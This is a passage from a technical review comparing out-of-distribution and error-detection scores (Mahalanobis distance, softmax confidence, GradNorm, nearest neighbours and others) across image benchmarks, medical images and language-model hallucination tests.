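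Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations in collapsed features because it divides by their tiny variance. If a direction has a variance of 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the score. In practice, inverting a nearly singular covariance matrix requires adding a small constant to every variance, which weakens this effect. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation adds only about 1. If the network has suppressed this direction for unfamiliar inputs too, the deviation might be only 0.01, which adds about 0.01.

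Complete collapse was rare in these experiments. In 38 of 40 training runs, OOD inputs still had more of their feature vector outside the main class directions than familiar inputs did. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual distances can't recover the difference when the suppressed directions carry almost nothing, and they leave open whether another score could.

Their own remedy trains the network both to classify and to reproduce some of the features of DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on varied images. The directions that separate the classes are first removed from these features. This training lowered the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on images from other domains by 11.6 points. DINOv2's own features were nearly perfect on such images, with an FPR95 of 1.09%, but their FPR95 was 81.21% on new classes of the same kind of image, such as a tissue type missing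 from the training data. Rich general features therefore don't replace features that distinguish the classes.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty instead trains the network to preserve distances between inputs. It uses layers that add a correction to their input, and it limits how much that correction can change with the input. If the correction changes by at most half as much as the input, two inputs that are 1 apart will be between 0.5 and 1.5 apart after the layer, so different inputs can't end up with identical features. After ten such layers, however, the guaranteed minimum distance is only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the network can still compress distances strongly.

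After training, the method fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class. A finished classifier would need retraining to benefit from the limit on the layers, so the method can no longer simply be added to one. Müller and Hein note that attempts to fit such density models to existing ImageNet classifiers have not succeeded so far.

Other training methods make classes more compact, which may harm the score. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean. Ray trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, joined features from a middle layer and a late one, scaled them to unit length and computed Mahalanobis distances. A small auxiliary network combined the distance with entropy and the cosine similarity to the class means. The average AUROC over three OOD sets was 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without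 it, although classification accuracy was slightly higher with CenterLoss (93.4% against 93.1%).

Using only the late layer gave 0.927. Ray compares this with the 0.948, but the one-layer version seems to have kept CenterLoss, so 0.937 is probably the fairer comparison. Each result comes from a single training run, and the differences are only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.0085 across five runs of the version with CenterLoss. Ray also trained the auxiliary network on house numbers and noise, which are two of the three OOD sources in the test. Leaving out the house numbers hardly changed the average, which was then 0.938.

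### Whether distance can identify OOD inputs

Li and colleagues argue that better distances can't solve the underlying problem, which is that an input can come from a new class and still have familiar features, or belong to a known class and have unusual ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of new images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the feature vectors lay almost entirely among those of the cats, because features that separate cats from vehicles also fit dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

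To measure how much this affects larger networks, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from OOD feature vectors using labelled examples of both. A real detector has no such examples, so they treat the oracle's errors on new images as the minimum for any score computed from the same features. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, the oracle fell clearly short of perfect separation with all four networks in their main experiment. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than 5 points below 100.

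The oracle is a useful guide, but a nonlinear score can beat it, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only divide feature space with a flat boundary. Suppose familiar images have a single feature with a value of −1 or 1, depending on their class, and OOD images have a value of 0. A linear classifier can't do better than an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance to the nearest class mean separates the groups perfectly. A nonlinear score may therefore avoid some of the errors that Li and colleagues call irreducible.

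Irrelevant directions also make Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting OOD images, which is the problem that the relative distance addresses. Li and colleagues used both ImageNet and OOD images to find the directions with the most variance, and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. Measuring Mahalanobis distance in these directions alone raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle.

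But the right directions depended on the OOD data. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but clearly worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. The relative distance, which chooses its directions without OOD examples, helped on ResNets, but on vision transformers it performed almost the same as the ordinary distance or slightly worse.

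Even a perfect description of the training data may not give the best score. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that follows a Gaussian with mean 0 for familiar inputs and mean 2 for OOD inputs, both with variance 1. Distance from the true mean, 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it also gives high scores to large negative values, which mostly come from familiar inputs. Distance from a wrong mean, such as −100, ranks inputs by the feature's value and gives an AUROC of 0.921. Choosing this mean requires knowing on which side the OOD inputs lie.

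They found a similar effect in the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, the Gaussian model fit the training features less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. This complicates the explanation in *Mahalanobis++*, which attributes the benefit of scaling features to unit length to a better Gaussian fit. Scaling may help mainly because it removes the influence of feature length, whether or not it makes the features more Gaussian.

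The results with scaled features also limit the argument of Li and colleagues, who did not test that version of the score. For SwinV2-B, scaling nearly halved the FPR95 on NINCO without OOD examples or further training, so the network's features already contained the necessary information, and computing the distance from unscaled features used it poorly. A large error from one distance score therefore doesn't prove that the features are inadequate.

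No rescaling can help much with the dogs, because the network gives them almost the same features as cats. The network has to learn the missing features in training, for example through pretraining on many more classes, which Li and colleagues found generally useful. Pretraining worked especially well when the data included the OOD classes. Some networks in their comparison were trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Softmax confidence detected ImageNet-OOD images much better in these networks than in others with similar accuracy.

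## The methods compared on the same models and data

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on networks and datasets they chose. These choices can matter more than the method, as GradNorm's widely varying results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN showed. A fair comparison requires computing every score on the same trained networks and inputs. The table lists what each method needs and where it is most likely to fail.

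| Method | Signal | Extra data | Extra computation per input | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Largest class probability | None | None | Confident errors |
| Gradient at the predicted label | 1 − confidence, times feature length (output layer) | None | None for the output layer, otherwise a backward pass | Confident errors |
| Gradient detector with the all-ones label | Gradient norms from every layer | Examples of unfamiliar inputs | A backward pass and a small network | Unfamiliar sources missing from its training |
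| GradNorm | Feature length, times distance of the output from uniform (output layer) | None | None for the output layer | Networks that give unfamiliar inputs long feature vectors |
| Squared gradient norm | Gradient of the predicted probability | Labelled answers, to check the direction | None for the output layer, otherwise a backward pass | Confident errors |
| Disagreement predictor | Feature vector | Several labels per training input | A small network | Classifier errors on inputs that people agree about |
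| ConfidNet | Feature vector | Labelled inputs, including some errors | A small network or a second full one | Errors unlike those in its training data |
| Language-model probe | Hidden state | Labelled or repeatedly sampled answers | Almost none | New kinds of question |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to stored examples | Training feature vectors | A search | Ambiguous inputs close to the training data |
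| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to class means | Labelled training data, once | A matrix product per class | Ambiguous inputs and short feature vectors |

### Small and large image datasets

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 methods for OOD detection. They trained three ResNet-18 classifiers on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and used one pretrained ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. They ran all the external scores on these same classifiers. They tuned the methods on separate OOD images, from classes that don't appear in the test, whereas many earlier studies had tuned theirs on the OOD test data.

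For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images showed digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that its near and far groups are hard to define by content. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for the detectors. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. ASH, which was designed for OOD detection, alters the hidden activations before computing an energy score.

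| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03 | 90.73 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 | 57.55 | 72.75 | 84.26 | 72.96 | 90.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
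| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 61.93 | 74.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 82.57 | 88.06 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance beat softmax confidence by 2.6 points on near-OOD images and 2.2 on far-OOD images. The standard deviations over the three training runs were below 0.5 for both scores, so this lead is unlikely to be chance. GradNorm was only slightly better than random. On the full ImageNet, GradNorm and nearest-neighbour distance both beat softmax confidence by about 5 points on far-OOD images, but on near-OOD images GradNorm was 3 points worse than softmax confidence and nearest-neighbour distance was 5 points worse.

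The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did badly on ImageNet, and the multi-layer version did even worse. On CIFAR-10, the multi-layer version scored 60.43 on near-OOD images, compared with 84.20 for the last layer alone. Lee, Lee and colleagues had found that the additional layers helped when they tuned the method on the same OOD source they tested it on. The OpenOOD result suggests that this benefit depends heavily on knowing the source in advance.

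Relative Mahalanobis distance was more consistent. It beat softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet, and was at most about 2 points worse on ImageNet-200.

Zhang and colleagues also measured running times on batches of 200 ImageNet images. Softmax confidence added almost no time to the forward pass, but they list nearest neighbours and ASH among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer. Sun and colleagues had measured a much smaller increase for nearest neighbours. The added time probably depends on the search software and the batch size.

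### Why the order changes

Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every dataset, and they blame this partly on the inconsistent tests researchers used to develop the methods. A score designed on ImageNet may rely on a property that CIFAR-10 classifiers don't have. GradNorm, for example, relies partly on feature length, which Igoe and colleagues found helpful on ImageNet but not on small datasets.

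The type of network doesn't fully explain this difference. GradNorm's far-OOD result was 57.55 on CIFAR-10 and 84.26 on ImageNet-200, although both classifiers were ResNet-18s. The training images differed in size and variety, so the comparison doesn't identify a single cause.

The order can also change when only the OOD images change, as the ImageNet columns show. Near-OOD images probably share many features with known classes, so neither the length nor the position of their feature vectors looks unusual. The classifier may still be unsure which known class fits best, and softmax confidence can detect that. A close-up of a texture may have very unusual features even if the classifier is confident about it.

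The number of classes may also help explain why nearest neighbours beat softmax confidence on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. Training images from CIFAR-10's ten classes can leave large regions of feature space empty, while those from ImageNet's thousand classes probably fill more of it. An image from a new class is then more likely to land near a stored vector in ImageNet.

The ranking of the scores can also change with the architecture. On ImageNet, ASH was the best external score with the ResNet-50 but did much worse with two vision transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T. Relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better with the transformers than with the ResNet-50. The transformers were about 5 percentage points more accurate as classifiers but had no clear advantage in OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most scores are too closely adapted to convolutional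 networks.

Results also depend on which images count as familiar. In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, blurred or noisy photographs, drawings and newly collected images of known classes also count as familiar. On ImageNet, this lowered the detection score of softmax confidence from 76.02 to 60.79 on near-OOD images and from 85.23 to 72.32 on far-OOD images. GradNorm's scores fell less, to 62.70 and 83.49, and were higher than those of softmax confidence on both groups.

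Like the usual OOD test, this one penalizes scores for flagging familiar images that the classifier got wrong. It has many more such images, since the classifier labelled only 54% of the familiar images correctly when the altered ones were included. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, because a person would still recognize it. That is a reasonable aim for finding new classes, but someone deciding whether to trust the classifier's answer would want a warning if it had mistaken the dog for a cat.

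### OOD images from ImageNet's own test data

OOD images usually come from a different collection than the training images, so a detector may detect differences between the collections instead of new classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by looking for OOD images among the mislabelled images in ImageNet's own validation set. One image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a fish that is not among the thousand classes.

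They started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Two people checked each image with the help of a language model's description, reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 images as OOD, found a valid ImageNet object in 962, and excluded the other 980 because they couldn't agree on a label or identify the content.

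Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 external scores on eight networks. The lowest FPR95 for any combination was 64.4%, so even the best detector accepted almost two thirds of the OOD images. Random scores would accept about 95%. The table averages the published results for seven of the scores over the eight networks. "Unit length" means the features were scaled as in *Mahalanobis++*.

| Score | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC × 100 |
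|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Energy | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.0 | 69.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Mahalanobis with unit length | 72.1 | 78.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.2 | 78.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis with unit length | 70.3 | 79.6 |

On every network, one of the four Mahalanobis scores had the lowest FPR95 or came within 2.3 points of it. Choosing the best of four scores on the test data makes the result look better than it should, but even on its own, the relative version with unit length had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on all eight networks, by 2.4 to 15.8 points. The ordinary version was much less reliable. With DINOv3-7B, a very large vision model, it accepted 93.0% of the OOD images, compared with 64.4% for the relative version with unit length.

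Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than softmax confidence on seven of the eight networks. ASH, the best external score on ImageNet in OpenOOD, accepted between 86% and 96% of the out-of-distribution images. GradNorm was not among the 21 scores.

With only 655 images, the margin of error for each FPR95 is up to 3.9 percentage points, so gaps of two or three points between the leading scores may be due to chance. The images are also unusually difficult, because each had already been mistaken for a member of an ImageNet class. More than half show something closely related to the class on the original label, such as a different breed of dog. EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the comparison, had an FPR95 of 65.0% on these images with its best score, but 16.9% on NINCO.

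Some older OOD collections include images of objects from ImageNet classes. Detectors are marked wrong for correctly accepting these images, so they look worse than they are. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared results on 11 collections with results on smaller samples of them, from which the NINCO team had removed such images. EVA02-L's average FPR95 fell from 22.6% on the full collections to 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD collections that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet, it fell from 33.1% to 24.0%.

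Vision-language models did better on the new images. They compare an image with class names written as text, so users can add names of classes that should count as unfamiliar. When a language model supplied about 20 closely related class names for each ImageNet class, the best FPR95 was about 51%. With the true names of the OOD classes, it fell to 6.0%. No detector would have that list in practice, so this is an ideal case, like the oracle of Li and colleagues. Still, these models evidently have features that distinguish most of the new classes. The owner of a finished classifier can use those features only by adding another large model or switching to one.

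None of these tests used images altered to fool a detector. Zhang and colleagues cite Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), who found that an adversary choosing the inputs can easily defeat existing OOD detectors.

### Detecting errors instead of new classes

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores by how well they prevent a classifier's errors from going unnoticed. They trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on 23 combinations of training and test data. The test data included ordinary images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and entirely new classes. They tested twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers.

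According to their abstract, softmax confidence is the best method overall. The table ranks the methods on the six ordinary test sets, where 1 is best. ConfidNet ran only on the convolutional networks, and Mahalanobis distance only on the transformers. CAMELYON contains tissue images, and BREEDS contains ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes.

| Score | iWildCam | BREEDS | CAMELYON | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
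|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Convolutional network, 12 scores* | | | | | | |
| Softmax confidence, one forward pass | 6 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Softmax confidence, averaged over dropout | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ConfidNet | 12 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| *Vision transformer, 9 scores* | | | | | | |
| Softmax confidence, one forward pass | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

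On the convolutional networks, softmax confidence did best when it averaged the network's output over 50 forward passes with dropout. With a single pass, it did no better than ConfidNet on average. The conclusion that softmax confidence performs best therefore gives only limited support to the single-pass version, which is the low-compute baseline that the external scores in this comparison have to beat. The support is stronger on the transformers, where softmax confidence with one forward pass ranked first or second in all six tests with corrupted images or new subclasses.

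ConfidNet's results varied widely. It ranked first on new subclasses in CAMELYON but last on iWildCam's ordinary test images, where its AUROC for detecting errors was 70.8, against 89.1 for softmax confidence. Having too few errors to learn from could explain some of its failures, but it slightly outperformed single-pass softmax confidence on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the classifiers made few errors on test images.

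Ranks can exaggerate small differences. On BREEDS, softmax confidence ranked fifth and ConfidNet eighth, but their average error rates among accepted answers were 0.819% and 0.830%.

Mahalanobis distance ranked first in 7 of the 11 tests with new classes, but in none of the other 12. On ordinary test images, it came last on five of the six datasets. It detects inputs that differ from the training data, while most errors on ordinary test images occur on inputs that resemble that data.

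This contrast supports the main argument of Jaeger and colleagues, that whenever there is a classifier, a score should be tested on how well it detects that classifier's actual errors. Most papers on OOD detection say they aim to prevent a classifier's errors, but they test only whether a score can detect new classes. A deployed classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, corrupted images and new subclasses. Jaeger and colleagues accept the usual test for anomaly detection, where there may be no classes to predict. For tests with new classes, they leave out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that a score is neither rewarded nor penalized for flagging them.

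### Separating the score from the classifier

Jaeger and colleagues measure the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, because this average reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the score. Suppose a classifier answers four questions, two correctly, and gives both correct answers higher confidence than the wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but if we accept its one, two, three or four most confident answers, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21.

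Suppose a second classifier gets three answers right and one wrong, and the wrong answer has the third-highest confidence. Its AUROC is only 0.67, because one correct answer has lower confidence than the mistake. Its error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. The second classifier ranks its answers less well than the first, but fewer of its mistakes go undetected.

The same thing happened with ConfidNet and dropout on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC (88.9 against 87.5), but the classifier that averaged over dropout was more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and had a lower average error rate among accepted answers.

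Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer AUROC for the opposite reason. They want to measure how well a score ranks answers, and a more accurate classifier can hide a poor score. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice matters most when a method changes the classifier, as ensembles do. An external score leaves the predictions unchanged, so accuracy is the same as with softmax confidence on the same network.

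### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine methods on six medical image datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They trained each classifier with five random seeds and tested it only on images that resembled the training data, since most images in a hospital should. No method consistently beat softmax confidence.

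The comparison included ConfidNet and the distance-based Trust Score. Trust Score did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax confidence on kidney cells and chest X-rays. The classes in those two datasets overlapped more in feature space, so the nearest examples were less informative. Ensembling three networks improved accuracy but didn't consistently improve the ranking of their answers.

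Bernhardt and colleagues also explain why softmax confidence can detect errors well even when it is far too high. They simulated a model whose confidence matched its accuracy, then compressed all its confidence values to between 0.9 and 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.45, but the AUROC stayed at 0.82 because the answers kept the same order when ranked by confidence. Methods that bring confidence closer to accuracy therefore don't necessarily help detect errors.

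On most of the datasets, softmax confidence still missed a large share of errors, even when the threshold wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers. Averaging over dropout brought no consistent gain here, unlike in the results of Jaeger and colleagues. Bernhardt and colleagues used 10 forward passes instead of 50 but saw no notable improvement with more. They also trained every classifier with dropout, including the one for the softmax baseline, so that only the score differed.

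The later blood-test experiment by Khalin and colleagues did improve on a single network's confidence, but it used extra networks and experts' votes, which most methods in the medical comparison did not have.

### Wrong answers from language models

Distance scores have a similar weakness when used to find a language model's mistakes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 scores on three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B) and four tasks. In RAGTruth, the models had to stick to documents they were given. In the other tasks, they had to give short facts, write long factual answers, and point out when they were asked about something that doesn't exist.

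For each task, Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distance scores on 1,000 examples and tested them on about 2,000 others. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. They suggest that a false answer needn't look unusual, because the same model generates both true and false answers. The examples used for fitting also came from the same task as the test, so the test contained little unfamiliar material for a distance score to detect.

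This result applies to distances fitted to typical answers, not to every method that uses hidden states. A probe trained on labelled errors can use a direction in which true and false answers differ, even if both are equally close to the average. The comparison included neither such probes nor gradient scores.

Some of the best average results came from scores based on token probabilities. One is the probability of the whole answer. Another, Claim-Conditioned Probability, checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning. A third multiplies an uncertainty score based on the answer's probability by a measure of how much sampled answers differ from that answer.

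*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for uncertainty scores, includes a hybrid method that merges the rankings from token probabilities and distances. The reasoning is that probabilities can reveal ambiguous questions and distances can reveal unfamiliar ones. The distance part requires little computation or memory but needs training data. Such a combination should help most when users ask questions unlike the training data. With image classifiers, Li, Sha and colleagues similarly found that adding an OOD score to softmax confidence helped mainly on far-OOD inputs. On a task where distances barely separate true from false answers, giving them much weight could make the ranking worse.

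As with images, the best score depends on the test. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings of the scores using Kendall's τ, where 1 means complete agreement. The average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13 between different tasks for the same model and 0.30 to 0.71 between different models on the same task, so the task affected the ranking more than the model did.

Answer length also explained some of the results. On RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty score. This was because 85% of the longest fifth of answers contained an unsupported statement, compared with 27% of the shortest fifth. Among answers of similar length, the token count performed close to chance. An uncertainty score that rises with length can therefore do well on such a test without identifying which of two equally long answers contains an unsupported statement.
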